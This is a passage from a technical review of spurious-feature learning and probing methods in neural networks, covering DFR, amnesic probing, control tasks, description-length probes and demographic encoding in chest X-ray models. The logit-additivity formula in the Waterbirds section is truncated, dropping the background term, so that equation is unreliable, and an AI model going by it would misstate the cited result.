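LaBonte and Muthukumar also proved that a spurious feature can dominate for as long as a network would normally need to learn the core one. Their inputs have d coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label is −x₁x₂. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) of x₁ and x₂: the label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match, so neither coordinate predicts it alone. The spurious feature is a third coordinate, x₃, which equals the label in all but a fraction μ of examples. The network has two layers of weights, both trained on fresh data at every step.

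At first, the weights on both features grow at a rate proportional to their size. But the spurious feature, x₃, predicts the label directly, which gives its weights an initial advantage of a factor of about √d. Proportional growth then widens the difference until the network classifies almost every example by x₃.

In the second phase, the network becomes confident about the majority examples, so they contribute little to the gradient. If the minority share is small enough, the minority examples cannot make up for this, and the weights on the core feature hardly grow. By the time the network could have learned XOR without x₃, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as d increases.

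The proof requires the minority share to shrink faster than 1/log d as the input dimension d grows. This condition does not give a percentage threshold for a particular dataset, because it only describes how the share changes with d. The proof also covers training only up to a fixed time, so it does not show whether the network would learn XOR later.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for a constant minority share, only simulations and the single-neuron calculation. In simulations with 100 input coordinates and ten neurons, a large enough minority share made the spurious weights grow too far and then shrink. Several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, while others kept the spurious feature.

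Their theorem concerns the network's predictions, and they did not fit a probe. A linear classifier might still recover the product x₁x₂ from a very wide layer of almost untrained neurons, just as a probe can decode some features from untrained image networks. The theorem shows that training can fail to develop the core feature, but it does not show that the feature is always undecodable.

### Features that majority examples do not teach

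*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) studies which feature controls a network's output early in training. It represents each input as the sum of a core vector v_c, a spurious vector v_s and random noise. In the first training steps, a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear one, and each feature's contribution to the output grows steadily.

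With two equally large classes and a 95% correlation, the core feature's contribution grows in proportion to ‖v_c‖² and the spurious feature's in proportion to 0.9‖v_s‖². The factor of 0.9 is the difference between the shares of the two classes that have the spurious feature (95% and 5%). The core contribution grows slightly faster if the two vectors have the same length, but the spurious contribution grows 3.6 times as fast as the core one if its vector is twice as long.

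Noise matters more at the end of this almost linear phase. Let R_c and R_s be each feature's noise divided by the length of its vector. Yang and colleagues proved that, if minority groups are small enough, the core feature's contribution on majority examples is at most about

√2 · R_s / R_c

where the labels are +1 and −1. With R_s = 0.1 and R_c = 1, for example, the core feature can contribute at most about 0.14. As in the model of Ye and colleagues, a less noisy spurious feature crowds out the core one. The two kinds of noise differ, though. Here it is variation in how a feature appears in the input, whereas Ye and colleagues measured how often the feature and the label disagree.

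Yang and colleagues argue that the network then never learns the core feature from the majority groups, because the spurious feature has already reduced the loss on those examples to almost zero. Later in training, it can memorize the few minority examples instead of learning what they have in common. This account of later training is plausible, but the theorem covers only the early phase.

A probe can still succeed on a feature that contributes little to the output. In Yang and colleagues' own comparisons, a version of DFR that uses group-balanced training data reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 62.6% for ERM.

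In their results, the probe does less well on UrbanCars, where the task is to tell urban cars from country cars and the spurious features are the background and a nearby object, such as a fireplug or a cow. Worst-group accuracy was 28.4% for ERM, 44.5% for DFR and 75.2% for group DRO. The 31-point gap between DFR and group DRO could mean that ERM had not fully learned the type of car. But refitting on training data had already given misleadingly low results on CivilComments and CelebA, so only a refit on held-out images could settle the question. If the gap remained, UrbanCars would be an exception to the finding that balanced training does little to improve the features.

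### Separate neurons for the two features

When a network does learn both the core and spurious features, they may be in different neurons, which would make refitting the last layer easier. Qiu and colleagues observed this separation in their networks trained on products of inputs, where some neurons kept large weights on the spurious inputs throughout training and others gradually developed large weights on the core inputs. After refitting on balanced data, the average last-layer weight on the spurious neurons fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while the weight on the core neurons fell from 1.53 to 0.57.

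This division of neurons could also keep the core feature out of the representation. Qiu and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, neurons devoted to the spurious feature receive no gradient towards the core feature late in training. They point out that a small network might then have too few free neurons to learn the core feature at all.

The evidence from image networks is weaker. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 once for each feature and counted the coordinates with large weights.

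| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Both | Expected overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 10 |

They interpret the small overlap as a sign of two separate subnetworks. But two random selections of the same sizes from the 2,048 coordinates would overlap about as much, as the last column shows, so the counts do not show that training actively separates the features. Removing the shared coordinates did little harm to classifying either feature, so a probe does not depend on them much.

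### Conditions for a missing core feature

No single condition determines whether the core feature is missing. The conditions below are rough guides, mainly for networks trained from random weights, because a pretrained network may already encode a core feature that it would not learn from the training data.

| Condition | Core feature probably decodable | Core feature probably weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
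| Correlation strength | At least 5% of examples break the correlation | Almost none do, especially well under 1% |
| Relative difficulty | The two features are similarly hard, or need similar filters | The core feature is much harder and needs filters that the spurious one does not |
| Relative noise | The label follows the core feature more reliably than the spurious one | Wrong labels are more common than exceptions to the spurious correlation |
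| Training length | Training continues well after the network has learned the spurious feature | Training stops soon after that point |
| Data size | There are enough varied examples to learn the core feature, including many minority examples | The network can memorize the few minority examples, or the whole dataset is too small for the task |

Training length matters least for pretrained networks, since a few epochs were enough in experiments by Izmailov and colleagues. If many labels are wrong, longer training may not help, because the lower bound of Ye and colleagues holds even after unlimited training.

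## Does decodability show whether the network uses the feature?

Decodability does not show whether a network uses a feature. A successful probe shows that the network encodes the core feature, but the probe can succeed equally well whether the original last layer ignores that feature or gives it too little weight. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change something in the input or inside the network and measure how the network's output changes. On Waterbirds, the best-known example, such tests show that the network does use the bird but that the background outweighs it in the images the network gets wrong, so "encoded but unused" is a poor description.

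### From decodable to used

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, ask separately whether some decoder can predict a feature from a network's activations, whether later parts of the network could easily extract it, and whether they do. A successful decoder may reveal little about the network, a problem neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals, although the retina does not recognize objects. A linear probe on the representation is more informative, but it shows only that the last layer could extract the feature.

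*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that make these distinctions testable. It studies π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Let φ(z) = w·z + b be a linear probe that estimates a feature ζ from the activation z.

- Weak decodability: the probe is accurate on new data from the distribution it was fitted to.
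- Strong decodability: the same probe, without refitting, stays accurate when researchers alter the inputs on which the feature depends.
- Steerability: shifting the activation until the probe gives a different value ζ′ makes the model act as it would if the feature really had that value.

The shift for the steering test is

z̃ = z + ((ζ′ − ζ) / ‖w‖²) w

On biased Waterbirds data, a probe could pass the weak test by relying on the background alone. DFR's balanced data prevent this. A direct test of strong decodability would edit individual images. The probe's prediction should change when an edit replaces the bird with another type, but not when it changes only the background.

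In the robot model π0.5, the feature was task progress, defined as the share of the task's time remaining. A probe on the first layer of the model's language model predicted it very well (R² = 0.95). When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, the probe's output stayed almost the same. The probe apparently relied on the images and not the instruction, so progress was only weakly decodable with this probe.

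They then fitted a probe to a later layer and included altered instructions in its training data. This probe did respond to the instruction, although its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, but training the probe on the same kind of alteration used to test it makes the test easier than their definition suggests.

In the steering experiment, adding the first probe's progress direction to the first layer's activations did not change the progress that probes decoded from later layers, and it did not make the robot's actions resemble those from later in the task. This is good evidence that the first probe's direction does not control the robot, but weaker evidence that the model does not use progress, because the experiment used neither the later layer nor the probe that responded to instructions.

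Steering can also fail for a feature that the network does use, because the direction that best decodes a feature may differ from the direction in which the representation moves when the feature changes. Suppose the representation is (y + n, n), where y is the core feature and n is noise that affects both coordinates. The best probe has weights (1, −1), which cancel the noise and recover y exactly. Let the last layer have weights (1, 1), so its score is y + 2n. If y changes from +1 to −1, the score falls by 2. But steering along the probe's weights adds (−1, +1) to the representation, which leaves the score unchanged.

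### Properties the task does not need

Between 2016 and 2019, probing studies found a great deal of information in networks' activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of this information. One reason for caution is that networks encode properties that cannot help with their task.

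Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this with MultiNLI in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They selected sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network decide whether one sentence followed from the other. They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object.

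The two sets of networks gave almost the same results. In a recurrent network that averages its internal states over the sentence, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy when the network was trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it was trained on ordinary ones. Guessing the tense would give 50%. For the number of the subject, the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the same kind of network started from random word vectors and was trained on all of MultiNLI, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. ImageNet pretraining has a similar effect on Waterbirds, where a probe succeeds before the network has trained on any Waterbirds images.

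Networks can encode information they don't need even without pretraining. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks from scratch on a synthetic task, determining whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks encoded it less well but did the main task equally well, so spare capacity may help networks retain irrelevant information.

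These experiments show that a feature can be decodable without being useful for the task. They do not quite show that the networks ignored the feature, because the researchers never changed a sentence's tense to see whether the network's answer changed. A network trained only on past-tense sentences has had no chance to learn that tense is irrelevant, so switching a sentence to the present tense might still change its output.

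### Removing a property

*Amnesic probing* tests use directly, by deleting a property from the activations and measuring what happens to the network's main task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT's prediction of words. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the subspace that this classifier's weights cannot detect.
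3. Repeat with new classifiers until none does better than always guessing the commonest value.
4. Pass the changed activations to the word-prediction layer and record the output.

Removing any directions can damage a network, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they added back the correct value of the property, retrained the final layer and checked whether performance recovered.

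The original method removed very large parts of the activation, including 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions for grammatical relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the six experiments with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the mean activation of that class and the mean of all the others. LEACE removes a similar number of directions and guarantees that no linear information about the property remains.

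| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Original method: property removed | Original method: random removal | Mean projection: property removed | Mean projection: random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
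| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | – | – |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | – | – |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | – | – |

The last four columns give BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was about 94% before any removal. The first three columns of figures come from Elazar and colleagues, and the two mean-projection columns from Dobrzeniecka and colleagues.

A probe could tell where phrases began and ended far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time. Yet deleting this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, though six are too few to rule out a relation.

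The result for phrase boundaries depends on where and how the researchers tested whether BERT uses them. Elazar and colleagues deleted the boundary information just before the word-prediction layer, and earlier layers may already have used it. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, about one point more than random deletion did. Phrase boundaries therefore had a small effect under the conditions BERT was trained for.

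The newer methods change the other results more. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the original method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech. By the method's own standard, this gave no evidence that BERT used either property. Mean projection again gave evidence that BERT used both, but the effect was smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by about 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 87 in the original experiment.

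Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. The original finding on phrase boundaries is less vulnerable, because an imprecise method tends to delete too much and so exaggerate a property's importance, yet here it deleted a few dozen directions without hurting the network's performance.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes scoring such methods on completeness C, which measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity S, which measures how well it preserves other properties. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero. One that removes the target property completely but has a selectivity of 0.2 has a reliability of 0.33.

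### Decodable but inert, causal but hard to decode

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between decodability and causality in both directions within one network. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a grid. The transformer has one vector, or token, for each patch of the image, and a separate classification token that collects information from the patches and determines the answer.

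The experiment used activation patching to test what affected the network's answer. This method copies a token's activation from one image into the network's processing of another. One image showed objects A and B, and the other showed only A, which was identical in both. Yet copying the activation of A's token from the two-object image into the processing of the one-object image, at a middle layer, changed the answer from 1 to 2.

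Probes decoded the total count poorly from object tokens at those middle layers. In the final layers, they decoded it with over 90% accuracy, but copying the object tokens there no longer changed the answer. A probe could decode the count from the classification token by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

This result follows partly from the transformer's design, because the object tokens can't affect the answer once the classification token has collected information from the patches for the last time. In a ResNet-50, by contrast, the last layer assigns a weight to every coordinate of the representation. An inert object token is therefore a clear example of unused information but a poor model of how a Waterbirds network represents the bird. Huang and Chang also tested only one network, with 20 pairs of images.

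A network's output can depend on a feature that a linear probe cannot decode. In the toy network, a linear probe cannot recover y from the representation (y·a, a). But with last-layer weights (2, 1), the score is a(2y + 1), so when a = +1, changing y from +1 to −1 changes the score from 3 to −1 and reverses the answer.

A feature may also affect the output through only some of the components that a probe uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model had instructions to answer incorrectly. The probe distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98.

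They broke the model's activations into components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is one of 16,384 directions and fᵢ is its strength for a particular input. They ranked the directions by their alignment with the probe's weights, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in fᵢ. Only two directions were in the top 16 of both rankings. They then deleted different sets of components and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False".

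| What they deleted | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 components chosen by their actual contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| 16 components high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 components most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random components | 0.8% |

The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. Deleting the whole probe direction changed nearly one answer in five, so what the probe decoded did affect the model's behaviour. The experiment shows that a probe's largest weights are a poor guide to which components affect that behaviour. Deleting a component that aligns closely with the probe does little if the component is rarely active. The results come from one layer of one model, and the autoencoder reproduces that layer's activations only approximately.

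Counting changed answers can also miss that a network uses a feature, because deleting the feature may shift the network's scores without changing any label. Elazar and colleagues avoided this problem by also measuring how much BERT's full distribution of predictions changed.

### Is the bird in Waterbirds unused?

The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without minority images had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary images but 94% on birds against a grey background. Both figures come from the network's own last layer. The bird must therefore affect the network's output, because a network that ignored it would give every grey image the same label and misclassify either all the waterbirds or all the landbirds.

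One possible objection is that the network might rely on the bird only when there is no background to use. Grey images are unlike anything it saw in training, and its behaviour on them may not reveal how it classifies ordinary photographs. The evidence against this comes from a comparison of scores that Kirichenko and colleagues call logit additivity. For a network trained on Waterbirds, they calculated the score for each complete image, for its bird alone and for its background alone. To a good approximation,

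score(bird and background) ≈ score(bird) + score

The bird therefore contributes about as much to the score in a complete photograph as it does against grey. If the network used the bird only when the background was missing, the sum would not match. As in the toy example, the network gets a minority image wrong when the background's contribution has the opposite sign to the bird's and outweighs it.

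The same comparison shows that the background does not outweigh the bird in every image. Across the test set, the scores for complete images correlated more strongly with the bird's score than with the background's. Bird and background are independent in the test set, so if the scores add, the bird's contribution must vary more than the background's. This is consistent with the results for networks trained on the standard data, which have roughly 74% worst-group accuracy and so classify most minority images correctly. In the network with 38.4% worst-group accuracy, the background outweighs the bird in most images of the worst group.

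Kirichenko and colleagues present their evidence for additivity as scatter plots, without a numerical measure of fit, so it is unclear how large the exceptions are. Additivity may also be unusually likely to hold on Waterbirds, because its images combine a bird and a background that have no natural relation.

### Telling outweighed from ignored on other datasets

Published accuracies suggest that a network trained on CelebA used more than gender to classify hair colour. A network that relied only on gender would call the same share of men blond whatever their hair colour. The ERM network of Kirichenko and colleagues had 95.3% accuracy on average and 46.9% on its worst group, presumably blond men. Men without blond hair make up about 41% of the training photographs. Even if all the network's errors involved these men, it would have called only about 12% of them blond, compared with 46.9% of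 blond men.

The network's score must therefore depend on something that distinguishes blond men from other men. Hair colour is the obvious candidate, but the calculation cannot rule out a correlated feature such as skin tone. The calculation suggests that the core feature is outweighed in CelebA too.

Accuracies are less useful when they reach zero, as on Dominoes with a perfect correlation. If the network classifies both kinds of bottom half correctly when the top half is blacked out, it uses the bottom half. If it fails, the test is inconclusive, because the black area itself may be the cause.

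A feature can affect a network's scores too weakly to change any predicted label. To detect this, researchers could pair images that have the same spurious feature but different true labels, and calculate how often the image from the positive class scores higher. If the network ignores the core feature, and nothing else distinguishes the two sets of images, this rate should be about 50%. If the network uses the core feature but the spurious feature outweighs it, the rate should be higher, even when the network assigns all the images to one class. This comparison needs group labels for the test images but no further training.

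A more direct test would remove the spurious feature from the representation and keep the original last layer. Like the threshold correction of Menon and colleagues, this can correct the network's answers only if the core feature already affects the score. Comparing the results with those of DFR would be informative because DFR replaces the last-layer weights, whose effect is in question.

The direction to remove has to be estimated from group-balanced data. In the toy network with weights (1, 2), the difference between the mean representations for water and land on balanced data is (0, 2), and projecting it out removes only the background. If bird and background match in 95% of the data, the difference is (1.8, 2), which includes much of the bird. Projecting out that direction gives the score the wrong sign in all four groups, so a network that uses the bird correctly would appear to use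 it backwards. A probe for the background would reveal this error, because on balanced data it would still be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% after a correct removal. Removing random directions as a control would not reveal it, and neither would a probe for the bird, which can still be decoded perfectly from what remains.

### Race and sex in chest X-ray models

The same question applies to features that a network should not use. Networks can predict a patient's race or sex from a chest X-ray, and a network trained only to detect disease may also encode these attributes. If it relies on them, it may make more errors for some patients than for others. Two studies differ on how much the encoding reveals about this risk.

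In *Algorithmic Encoding of Protected Characteristics in Chest X-ray Disease Detection Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on two large public datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They concluded that fitting a new classifier to a disease network's features cannot by itself establish whether the network uses race or sex. They found that true and false positive rates differed between groups, but these differences partly disappeared when they resampled the test data to correct for differences in the groups' composition and in how common each disease was.

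Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, concluded that networks do use demographic shortcuts. They studied six collections of chest X-rays, along with images of skin and eyes, and found that networks that encoded demographic attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps in errors between groups. Training methods that correct for the shortcuts reduced the gaps on data like the training data, but the improvement often didn't carry over to new hospitals, where networks that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer.

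Part of the disagreement arises because a trend linking encoding to unequal errors across many networks does not prove that a particular network uses the attribute. Encoding can still be a useful warning sign when researchers choose between networks. But methods that reduce encoding also change other things about a network, so the trend does not show that encoding itself causes the unequal errors.

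Unequal error rates between groups don't prove that a network uses group membership either. Suppose a network scores only the severity of a disease and classifies a patient as ill when the score exceeds 0.5. If scores among ill patients follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 1 in one group and 0.5 in another, the network detects 69% of cases in the first group and 50% in the second. The network doesn't use group membership; it misses more cases in the second group because ill patients there have less severe disease on average. Resampling that balances only how common the disease is would not remove this gap.

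Conversely, a classifier can use an attribute to make its errors more equal. Menon and colleagues' correction for CelebA and Waterbirds did this by setting a different threshold for each value of the spurious attribute. To test whether a disease network uses race harmfully, researchers would have to remove race from its representation, leave the last layer unchanged, and check whether the gap in errors shrinks among patients with comparable disease. They would also have to check that the signs of disease remain, since an attribute and an illness can affect the same parts of an image.

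## What can make a probe result misleading?

Probe accuracy can be too high because the probe learned the task from its own training data, or because it used a feature that merely correlates with the target. It can be too low because the information isn't linearly available or because the probe had too few examples. Small differences between probe results may be due to chance. There is a control that can detect each of these errors, but few studies run all of the controls.

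### A probe that learns the task itself

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it might learn the task from them instead of reading a feature that the network has already computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this with ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. The probes had to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 tags.

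For comparison, they built a control task. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to each occurrence of the word. Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is then defined as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
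|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was barely better than the linear one at the real task, but it could memorize almost all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. These results support the use of linear probes, although even the linear probe learned a large share of the random tags.

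Control tasks need some adjustment for images. If every photograph had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new photographs, so the control would always give chance accuracy. The labels have to be assigned to something that recurs across photographs, as words recur across sentences. The birds in Waterbirds come from 200 species, so a control could randomly label each species as a waterbird or a landbird. If a probe did almost as well on these labels as on the real ones, it would be recognizing species and memorizing their labels. The network would still encode the bird's species, but not necessarily a general difference between waterbirds and landbirds.

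A probe's low selectivity can come from the representation rather than the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that random labels can be easy to predict if, for example, the representation clearly encodes word identity. The paper's own method, which reads properties by prompting the language model, scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests gave evidence against that ranking.

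### Measuring how hard the probe has to work

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. The measure, called description length, is the total number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the representations. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a good probe shortens the message.

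The receiver also needs the probe. In the version that is easiest to use, called online coding, the sender never transmits it:

1. Send the first block of labels without compression.
2. Let both sides fit the same probe to the labels sent so far.
3. Use that probe to compress the next block.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

With K classes and t₁ labels in the first block, the description length is

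L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | representations)

where pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first i blocks. Take 500 labels from two classes, with 50 in the first block. If a probe needs 0.4 bits per label from then on, the total is 50 + 450 × 0.4 = 230 bits. Suppose a probe on another network needs 0.9 bits per label for the next 50 labels, 0.8 for the following 100 and 0.4 for the last 300. Its total is 295 bits. The two probes end up equally good, but the second needs more examples to get there.

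Voita and Titov probed ELMo's word vectors before the model had taken any context into account. Accuracy was 93.7% for parts of speech and 96.3% for random tags, which would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better. But the description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the vectors, was 173,000 for parts of speech and 302,000 for random tags. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases and description length in none.

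Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). A study that uses DFR could get similar information by fitting the probe to increasing shares of the reweighting set and plotting its accuracy.

### Untrained networks and retraining every layer

Even an accurate and selective probe does not show what training contributed. Hewitt and Liang also fitted a linear probe to a network with random weights that took ELMo's word vectors as input. The probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% for its second. Without this baseline, the second layer's accuracy would look like strong evidence that the layer had learned grammar. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer.

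On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control in which they retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced images. It reached 35.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer. The 57-point gap makes this control look stronger than it is, because the full network has millions of weights to learn and the last layer only a few thousand, so a small dataset puts the full network at a much greater disadvantage. Their pretraining experiment is a closer control because it keeps the probe and its data the same and changes only the extractor. With an extractor trained on Waterbirds from random weights, DFR reached only 53.9%. This failure with a poor extractor is better evidence that the probe's usual success depends on the extractor.

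Neither control shows that ERM on Waterbirds produced the features, because a probe on the ImageNet network does nearly as well before fine-tuning. Probing before fine-tuning is the relevant baseline for a pretrained network. For networks trained from random weights, the Dominoes control that used only the easy digit is a similar baseline.

### A probe that reads a correlated feature

A probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the target itself is easy to decode. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) made conditions as favourable as possible for a probe to learn only the target concept's features, but the probe still gave some weight to other features.

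In the toy representation (y, a), the bird y predicts every label perfectly, so a probe doesn't need the background a. But suppose the two agree in 95% of the probe's training data, and the loss includes an L2 penalty of 0.05(u² + v²) on the weights u and v. The best weights are then about (1.25, 0.84), so the background gets two thirds as much weight as the bird. Spreading the weight over both coordinates gives the majority examples a large margin at a lower penalty. With balanced data, the best weight on the background is zero.

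DFR's balanced reweighting set serves as a control as well as a training set, but it balances only attributes that have labels. Suppose hair colour in CelebA also correlates with make-up, and nobody has labelled make-up. The correlation could remain in both the reweighting set and the test set, and worst-group accuracy would not show that the probe relied on make-up.

When researchers know the confounding attribute but cannot balance it, they can design a control task based on it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning back into the model will produce the right answer. States from earlier in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone.

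One of its controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. This keeps the relation between position and success but removes everything else the probe could learn. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another. For Waterbirds, the equivalent would be to shuffle the bird labels within each background.

### A last layer that still responds to the spurious feature

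Retraining the last layer on balanced data (DFR) may not remove the influence of the spurious feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applies DFR to the task of telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs from the ISIC archive. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. The researchers created the missing group by pasting patches into malignant photographs in the validation and test sets.

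| Group | ERM | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on the worst group rises from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before DFR. Under the usual definition, the lowest accuracy of any group, worst-group accuracy rises only to 77.7%, because the worst group after DFR is benign lesions without a patch.

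Class activation maps highlight the regions of an image that contribute most to the network's score. After DFR, the maps focused more on the lesion but still highlighted the patch in some photographs. Some coordinates of the representation responded only to patches or other irrelevant regions, and others only to lesions. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. DFR kept some of these mixed coordinates.

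Mixed coordinates alone do not prove that the new classifier relies on patches. For example, if the representation is (y + a, a), where y is the label and a indicates a patch, the first coordinate is mixed, but weights of (1, −1) recover y exactly. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the activation maps may be inaccurate and that the results may not apply to other datasets.

The group accuracies are better evidence that patches still matter. A classifier that ignored patches should be about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without them, but after DFR, accuracy is 13 points higher on those with patches. This is surprising, because a patch should make a malignant lesion look benign. One possible explanation is that pasted patches look different from real ones, and the new last layer learned to treat them as a sign of malignancy. The original network was equally accurate on malignant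 lesions with and without a pasted patch, so it may not have recognized the pasted patches as patches.

A direct control would be to add or erase a patch in a photograph and measure how much the classifier's score changes. The patches used to fit the last layer should look the same in both classes.

### A probe that prefers different features from a fine-tuned network

Exploratory experiments with a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, suggest that a probe does not reliably predict which of two correlated features fine-tuning would pick up, although it takes much less compute to train than a whole network. In the training data, the two features always occurred together. For example, every passage was either Spanish code or English prose. Tests on Spanish prose and English code then showed which feature a classifier had learned.

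The experiments covered 1,326 such contests between pairs drawn from 37 features. A single number per feature, its feature strength, predicted the winners of held-out contests with 96.5% accuracy for linear probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned networks. However, a feature's strength for probes correlated only weakly with its strength for fine-tuning. Strength for probes closely followed how far the feature shifted the network's average activations, a relation that was much weaker for fine-tuned networks. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually steered fine-tuning towards it but barely affected the probe.

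These results are preliminary, and the experimenters thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong. The results suggest that a probe fitted to biased data is a poor guide to what ERM would learn from the same data. The control is to fine-tune the network as well, and to test both classifiers on examples where the two features disagree. The results do not undermine DFR, because its balanced data make the intended feature the only useful one.

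### A probe that fails

A failed probe is weak evidence that the network lacks a feature. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and which colour that player has. This resembles the toy representation (y·a, a), from which no linear probe can recover y.

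A more flexible probe can help detect such cases, if a control task shows that it isn't just memorizing. Kirichenko and colleagues tried something similar by retraining the last two layers instead of one. Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA, no better than with the last layer alone. This gives no sign that a linear probe misses much on these datasets, although a more flexible classifier also needs more data.

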